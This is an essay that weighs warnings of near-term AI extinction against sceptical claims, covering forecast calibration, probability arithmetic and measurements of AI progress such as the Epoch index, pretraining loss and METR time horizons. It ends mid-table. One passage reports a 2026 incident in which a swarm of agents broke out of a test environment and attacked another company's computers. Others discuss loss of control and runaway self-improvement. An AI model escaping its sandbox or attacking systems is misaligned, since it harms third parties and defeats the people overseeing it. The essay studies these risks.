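# Is the fear of a near-term AI apocalypse overstated? Weighing alarm, hype and the real limits of language models

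## The two claims, and what it means for either to be miscalibrated

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of their developers think later versions could escape human control and cause human extinction. Other researchers, and many commentators, think the technology is running into its limits or that the warnings are hype. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for alarm before these chatbots existed, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from one of the leading companies.

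Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on 8 September. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In a thread on X, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted the post the next day. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." On 11 September Coxon put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% if the companies do not get things in check, according to a paraphrase in TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026).

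The replies were quick and scornful. On 10 September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and argued that nobody had explained how a machine would kill everyone. The same day Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Four days later, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) complained that Hubinger's figure "seems plucked out of thin air".

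### "Could", "will" and by when

"Could" means that something is possible, without specifying how likely it is, so a person who thinks the chance is 1% can use the word truthfully. "Will" means something close to certainty, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger used it. Marcus denied in his headline that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030, but Coxon had not claimed that, so a reader who puts the chance at 2% can agree with both men.

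Coxon's sentence is also, strictly, a report of what other people believe. Marcus accepts that part of it and thinks Coxon was well placed to give it. Axios noted that some critics suspect the companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. That suspicion fits Coxon less well, since he told Axios that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. But this is evidence only that he is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong about the risk.

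The deadlines differ too. In September 2026 the end of the decade was about four years off, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If the risk were equal in every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be roughly 1% a year, or about 4% over the first four years. Hubinger does not seem to think it is equal. In a follow-up that NDTV quoted, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On that view most of the danger comes after such a system exists, so the share that falls before 2030 depends on when somebody builds one. According to i24NEWS, Coxon told CNN that runaway self-improvement could begin as soon as 2027. Hubinger's post contains no such date. Press coverage tended to confuse the two deadlines, and Williamson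 (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, attributed Hubinger's to Coxon.

Estimates that look alike may concern different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presents two side by side. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which includes many disasters that people would survive.

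Estimates of AI risk can double depending on how a survey words the question. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should have drawn the lower estimate. A figure of 5% or 10% in this debate is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two.

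### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. The first stage of training is pretraining. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the network receives text with the last word missing and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. Developers repeat this over a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts. The resulting model writes fluent text but is not yet a very useful assistant.

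Further training makes it one. Human workers choose the best of several replies to the same prompt, and developers use those choices to adjust the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest when a computer can quickly check the result, as with code that comes with tests or a formal mathematical proof.

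Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The longer they work, the more inference compute they use, meaning the computation needed to run a model rather than to train it. A developer can therefore get better answers from the same network by paying for more inference compute.

An agent is a language model with tools and a task of many steps. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains how agents work in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. An ordinary program sends the model a description of the goal and the current state, and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out whatever step the model proposes, records the result and prompts it again. Millions of software developers use agents to write and debug code. Some agents run for days without supervision, and Newport worries about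 those that also have hacking tools and few restrictions.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. One of the best known, GSM-8K, has more than eight thousand school arithmetic problems. A benchmark is saturated once the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them, and researchers then need a harder one. Some researchers now measure how long a task a model can finish, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

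### Taking the claims apart

The alarmed claim bundles at least five propositions:

- Progress stays fast, and each year's models do markedly more than the last year's.
- AI systems come to outperform human experts in nearly every field.
- People lose control of those systems and can no longer correct them or switch them off.
- The loss of control ends in extinction, and not in some lesser disaster.
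- All of this happens by a stated date.

Somebody can accept the claims at the top of this list and reject those at the bottom. Coxon himself gives different dates for different items. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, which is a claim about control rather than deaths.

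Because each step depends on the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. In an invented example, one person gives fast progress to 2030 a chance of 80%, superhuman systems by then 50% if progress is fast, loss of control 40% if such systems exist, and extinction 30% if control is lost. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or just under 5%. A second person who says 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% arrives at about 22%. They disagree only moderately at each step, but the second total is more than four times the first. This method counts only one route. Axios lists another, in which people use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, which doesn't require loss of control. A full estimate would have to add the other routes.

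The sceptical claim comes apart as well:

- Progress has stopped, and new models are no better than old ones.
- Progress has slowed, and the improvements are getting smaller.
- Progress is real but narrow: large in some kinds of work and slight in others.
- Progress is real but harmless, at least on the scale of a threat to the species.

Critics often treat these as supporting one another, but each needs its own evidence and some contradict others. Progress cannot have both stopped and merely slowed, and narrow progress may still be very fast where it occurs. The Yale Review argues for narrowness under the name "jagged intelligence", and also describes the view of AI as a "normal technology", one that changes society gradually, as the printing press did. The psychologist Steven Pinker is closer to the last line. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, describes him as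 arguing that AI might not be so dangerous after all. Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks AI is entirely harmless. Ball, for example, wants urgent legislation against fraud and deepfakes, and objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

A person can be right about one of these propositions and wrong about a related one. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was right about the direction but wrong about the date by years. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. But people still set the company's research priorities, and OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

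It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer from a model's limits that it can't do serious damage. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details in simple arithmetic problems made every model they tested do substantially worse. One problem asked for the total number of kiwis a boy had picked, and mentioned that five of them were rather small. Sceptics were right to conclude that the models of that time were unreliable in ways no schoolchild would be. Any who also concluded that such systems could do no serious damage were wrong by the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames the engineers, who had turned safeguards off and left the model a route to the internet. That is a fair point about responsibility,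 but the attack still took place. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but adds that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm".

### Calibration and the Brier score

A claim is miscalibrated when somebody holds it with more or less confidence than the evidence supports. We can test this exactly for a forecaster who states probabilities, by counting how often the events they gave a 70% chance happened. If about 70% of them did, and the same match holds at 10%, 40% and so on, the forecaster is well calibrated.

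The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters predict whether each of ten events will happen. They agree on which five are likely and which five are unlikely, and differ only in how sure they are. Four of the likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones.

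| | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Five likely events, four of which happen | says 80%; squared errors add up to 0.80 | says 99%; squared errors add up to 0.98 |
| Five unlikely events, one of which happens | says 20%; squared errors add up to 0.80 | says 1%; squared errors add up to 0.98 |
| Brier score (total divided by ten) | 0.16 | 0.196 |

The overconfident forecaster does slightly better on each of the eight questions that go as expected but much worse on the two surprises, which account for almost all of that forecaster's penalty. Giving 99% to an event that did not happen incurs the same penalty as giving 1% to one that did. Being certain that disaster is coming is the same kind of error as being certain that it is not. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Half of the ten events happened, so a third forecaster who said 50% every time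 would have been perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts would not have shown which events were more likely, and the score of 0.25 reflects that.

The dismissive side also makes forecasts, even when it gives no numbers. Some serious researchers put the risk of extinction at effectively zero, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). If the evidence supported 2%, Hubinger's figure would be at least five times too high and theirs would be too low. If it supported 15%, Hubinger would be well calibrated and their estimate would be far too low. The right number may not lie between the two camps' estimates.

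### What a 10% forecast risks, and why it matters

Humanity's survival to 2036 would not show that Hubinger was wrong, though many people will say it does. If a forecaster correctly gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, it will fail to happen nine times out of ten. Suppose a reader is evenly split between two views, an alarmed one that puts the chance of catastrophe over the decade at 10% and a calm one that puts it at 1%. A safe decade has a probability of 90% on the alarmed view and 99% on the calm one, so living through it should raise the reader's confidence in the calm view only from 50% to about 52%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but nobody would be alive to evaluate the forecasts.

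Ball's objection is stronger because it concerns where the number came from. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a frequency, and The Next Web was right to say that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements". Axios suggests that inside the companies, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Such a number still shows how seriously a person takes the possibility, and outsiders can test it indirectly. Several of the propositions above will be settled well before they could lead to any deaths: whether progress stays fast, whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether people keep control of the agents they already run. Forecasters can assign probabilities to these and be scored on their accuracy. Anyone who puts the probability of extinction at zero also needs to show how they derived it.

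A 10% chance of extinction would matter a great deal, even though humanity would more likely survive. Axios compares it to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to 800 million deaths. At 1%, which a moderate sceptic might accept, the average is still 80 million, more than enough to justify expensive precautions if they would work. At one in a million it is 8,000, and AI would be an ordinary hazard. So the order of magnitude matters much more than whether the true figure is 8% or 12%. The arithmetic leaves out the generations who would never be born, and it doesn't show which precautions would help. It is also easy to abuse, because even an invented probability looks urgent when multiplied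 by a large enough loss.

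## What it would mean for progress to hit a wall

Sceptics have been predicting the end of progress in AI since before ChatGPT existed. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. AI companies were relying on scaling, which means training bigger networks on more text with more computing power. Researchers at OpenAI had shown in 2020 that a model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve as all three grow. Marcus argued that the curve was an observation, not a law of nature, and that a model could get better at predicting text without coming to understand it. GPT-4 arrived a year later and was much better than earlier models. Marcus's opponents have teased him about the title ever since.

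His view gained ground in August 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent months raising expectations for GPT-5, but many users found it only slightly better than earlier models. Some preferred the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back within days. Less than a week after the release, Newport published an essay in The New Yorker called *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains after GPT-4 and that the companies had resorted to further training of existing models. He compared pretraining to building a car and the later training to tuning it, and doubted that tuning could turn a family car into a Ferrari.

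"Hitting a wall" can mean at least four things, and each would leave its own traces:

- Pretraining runs out. New networks would stop getting better at predicting text, however much a company spent on them.
- Longer thinking becomes too costly. Models would set records only at prices that hardly anyone would pay, and those prices would not come down.
- Reinforcement learning yields too little. Companies would multiply the computation they spend on it and get slivers of improvement in return.
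- Overall ability stops rising. New models would no longer beat old ones across a broad range of tests, whatever methods their makers used.

If one method stops producing gains, a company can switch to another. Only a halt in overall ability would mean that AI had stopped improving, so it makes sense to test for that first.

### Is overall ability still rising?

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress. GPT-2 would score zero on a set of research-level mathematics problems and so would the model before it, although GPT-2 was far more capable. At the other end, an easy benchmark soon saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

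score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If α were 2, a model one unit above the difficulty would score 88% and a model one unit below it 12%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark still get comparable numbers if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The calculation ignores release dates, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

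Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.5. The index assumes that one number can capture a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Anthropic's models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their scores predicted and worse on one that involved images. A model's score can therefore rise when it improves a lot at some kinds of work and hardly at all at others.

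The index helps to explain the disappointment with GPT-5. On the scale in the original paper, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. GPT-5 scored 1.05 units above GPT-4, about two years' progress. But it scored only 0.14 above o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released sixteen weeks earlier, compared with the 0.17 expected over that time at the average pace. More recent scores put the two even closer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3 a score of 149, one point below GPT-5. People who had been using o3 were right that GPT-5 was a small step, because earlier releases had already given them most of the improvement since GPT-4.

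One release says little about the trend, and in April 2026 Epoch tested the trend directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index itself;
- the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

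Epoch tried fitting eight curves to each measure's history, where y is the score and t is time. It first took the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | The level, the pace or both changed when reasoning models arrived |
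| Line with at most one bend | The pace may have changed once, at whatever date fits best |
| y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises at a rate that depends on a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | The pace multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | Progress becomes infinite on a particular date |

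With eight curves to choose from, one will always fit the past data, so Epoch judged them on their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date and compared its predictions with the models that came later. Then it moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the test. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether leaving out a few points would change which curve scored best.

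Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these, the two separate lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study can't establish an exact growth rate or show whether the pace is still increasing. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

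Epoch's analysis could have shown a slowdown even though none of its eight curves levels off, because the two-line and one-bend curves did not require the later line to be steeper. A more serious limitation, which the study acknowledges, is that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all. The study rules out a general halt up to the spring of 2026, but progress may still be fast in some fields and slow in others.

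### Pretraining stalled at OpenAI, then sped up

Developers track pretraining with a number called loss. They show the model text it has not seen before, record the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss is also called "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity.

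Companies usually keep these figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record back to GPT-3.5, hoping developers would agree on common limits to the pace of development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, attributes most of what modern AI can do to better prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

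Most of the recent improvement came late. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Newport was therefore largely right about OpenAI's pretraining when he wrote. The exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025 that had a similar loss to GPT-5.5 a year later. So a bigger network still predicted better, but OpenAI mostly chose not to sell one. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

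Then the loss began to fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

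This is strong evidence against the idea that pretraining has run out. A method near its end should show shrinking gains, and the usual scaling curves predict a gradual slowdown even for a method that still works well. Other companies' results support the same conclusion. Anthropic published its loss record on 4 December, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If so, the stall that sceptics noticed was partly specific to OpenAI. Magic, a much smaller company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

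The record does not show that the new pace will last. The forum user gw offers a mundane explanation for it in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. A company can clear such a backlog only once. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks anyone with a more dramatic explanation should first rule this one out.

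The measurement may also be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, a real improvement could have looked like a flat line. That would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it would not by itself produce the later drop in loss. The sample is also all code, so training on more code would lower the loss without necessarily making a model better at predicting other text.

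Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says added a great deal of ability but hardly changed the loss. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell sharply, but the trends in the Epoch index and METR's capability index did not change at the same time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, a skill that affects index scores but not loss. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how overall ability could keep rising while OpenAI's pretraining stalled, and why the index did not jump when pretraining recovered.

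### What longer thinking costs

A company pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for a model's reasoning every time somebody asks a question. Ord based the best economic argument for a wall on this difference. In essays from 2025 onwards, he argued that much of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them write far more before answering. On the charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, each equal improvement in score took several times as much computation as the one before. Ord also found that the hourly cost of some agents was approaching that of a human worker. If that continued, AI could keep setting records on long tasks while human workers remained cheaper.

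Part of this is well supported. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of benchmark prices to date for *The Price of Progress*, and concluded that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. A chart of record scores that leaves out the price therefore makes the technology look better than it is.

Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls several-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in one year and $10 to $40 in two. An ability that is a hundred times too expensive would become affordable in two to three years, so high cost would only delay its use.

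The price falls because chips get cheaper, companies compete, and better methods get the same result from less computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of the gains from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues put them at a factor of about 3 a year, Amodei guessed 4, and Epoch found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Epoch's figure is for training a model and Gundlach's is for running one, so the similar numbers only partly support each other. But none of the three has found the gains running out.

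Falling prices for old abilities do not fully answer Ord, who is concerned with the newest ones. In the discussion of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a reader proposed a better test, which compares how fast the cost of running the models rises with how fast the tasks they can complete get longer. If a model does tasks twice as long for twice the money, an hour's worth of work costs the same as before. That hour gets more expensive only if costs double faster than task lengths. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, concludes that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable spending.

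A price that keeps an agent out of ordinary offices may be trivial to a company that wants to speed up its own research, or to a government that wants to break into a rival's computers. A wall caused by high costs would therefore slow the spread of AI through the economy more than it would slow the developments that alarmed researchers worry about.

### What reinforcement learning yields

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than pretraining does. In pretraining a model gets a correction after every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single grade. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. Ord calculated that this makes reinforcement learning between a thousand and a million times less efficient as a source of information. From OpenAI's published results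 for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, he estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to produce the gain that pretraining gets from a hundred times more. That gain is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.

This poor rate of return was easy to overlook while companies spent little on reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Making reinforcement learning ten times bigger raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. Once each costs 100, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. On this account, the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning cheaply, which was possible only until its cost caught up with that of pretraining.

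Epoch replied that the efficiency estimate is based on little data. A few published curves, mostly from one company's early models, cannot establish how the method will behave at a much larger scale or after researchers have improved it. Counting bits can also mislead, because a grade on a proof bears directly on whether a model can finish one, unlike most of what the model learns from predicting web pages.

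If reinforcement learning had already reached its limit, the line for reasoning models in Epoch's study should have flattened, but by April 2026 it had not. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while the pace of Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's change to AI agents helping with the research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it came from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. If that is right, reinforcement learning was still producing large gains at the end of 2025, but each company gets the speed-up only once.

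The companies could settle this by publishing how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning and how much it improves their models. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects to limiting pretraining partly because developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, so the company evidently believes that further gains are possible. Ord may still be right about the direction, since a method can keep producing useful gains for years while yielding less for each additional dollar.

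### Curves that level off, and what they add up to

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, challenges the idea that AI ability grows exponentially. METR had reported that its time horizon, a measure of AI ability, doubled every seven months from 2019. The researchers took METR's data on 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which meant that growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve.

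Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is less damaging to METR than it sounds. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the time horizon, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Under their method, a 50% error counts for almost nothing when the horizon is one minute and a great deal when it is two hours, so the last few models largely determine the S-curve. Ge and colleagues also tested their curve on the data they had fitted it to, whereas Epoch tested its curves on later models.

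Their more elaborate version multiplies two parts of ability, the base model and the reasoning that reinforcement learning adds, and assumes that each follows an S-curve. The estimated curve for the base model is steepest in November 2024, and the one for reasoning is steepest in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens. The flattening follows from the assumptions, because the product of two S-curves must eventually level off and the model doesn't include a third method of improvement. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. They offered the model as a plausible alternative, said continued exponential growth was also plausible, and asked others to check both against later data.

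Those data now exist, and they favour continued growth. An S-curve is steepest at half its final height, and the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of an hour and a half to two hours, so the simple S-curve had a ceiling of three to four hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR had moved to newer and harder tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the change of tasks is unlikely to account for such a large gap. The two-part forecast was also wrong, since it predicted a plateau for months in which METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. Even the original seven-month trend was too slow. Extended from the roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes that GPT-5.1 Codex Max managed in November 2025, it would have given about nine hours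 a year later.

The reasoning behind the forecast has held up better than the forecast itself. Every method of improving AI may well level off, but overall progress can still look steady if new methods arrive in time. Suppose each new method adds 2 points to an index of ability in its first half-year, 8 in its second, 8 in its third, 2 in its fourth and nothing after that. One new method appears each year for three years, and then no more appear.

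| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | – | – | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method C | – | – | – | – | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Total gain | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

From the third half-year to the sixth, ability rises by 10 points each time, even though method A is exhausted by the fifth. A sceptic who studied only method A would have wrongly concluded that progress had hit a wall. But someone who looked only at the totals would have wrongly expected another 10 points in each of the seventh and eighth half-years, because the earlier totals showed no sign of a slowdown.

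Ge and colleagues prove a related result for methods that multiply each other's effects. If k methods each follow an S-curve and their steepest points come at regular intervals, ability at first grows in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. Each time a method levels off, the growth rate drops by one, so with three methods it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. A fixed set of methods therefore produces a gradual slowdown, and keeping the rate up requires new ones.

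The actual history resembles the table. Pretraining drove progress up to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning took over at OpenAI in 2024 and reached Anthropic about a year later, if nostalgebraist is right, and by 2026 pretraining was improving quickly again. That recovery does not fit the simple picture, in which a method that has levelled off never improves again. Researchers can revive old methods as well as invent new ones, so it is risky to declare a method finished. Extending the trend line to 2030 is still a bet that they will keep doing one or the other every year or two. They have done so since 2019, but no scaling law or theorem guarantees that they will continue.

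## Task length as a measure of progress

People often use METR's time horizon to extrapolate AI progress towards 2030. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. The AI Futures Project, which produced the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Much of the chart's appeal comes from its unit, since a two-hour task is easier for outsiders to picture than a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

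### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The January 2026 version has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They comprise 66 very short tasks, 157 from a set called HCAST and five research-engineering problems from a set called RE-Bench. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. A program marks each result as a success or a failure.

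METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. It gives them the same instructions as the model and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, so it used an expert's estimate.

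METR then gives the model tools, runs it six to eight times on each of the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also check suspicious runs in case the model passed by cheating. The result does not depend on how long the model takes.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time:

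P(success) = σ(a − b·log₂ t).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula behind the Epoch index, and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The value of a reflects how able the model is, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks belong to families of close variants, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. For example, sixteen variants of one problem together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

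The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which P equals 50%. This happens when a − b·log₂ t is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For an 80% success rate, a − b·log₂ t must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, because an 80% success rate means four successes for every failure.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that month. These two points determine the whole curve, in which the log-odds of success are a − b·log₂ t for a task of t minutes. The longer time is 5.48 times the shorter one, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero over that range, so b is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565. Since log₂ 137 is about 7.1, a is 0.565 × 7.1, or about 4.0. A b of 0.565 means that GPT-5's odds of success fall by about 43%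 each time a task doubles in length.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's success rate on the fitted curve |
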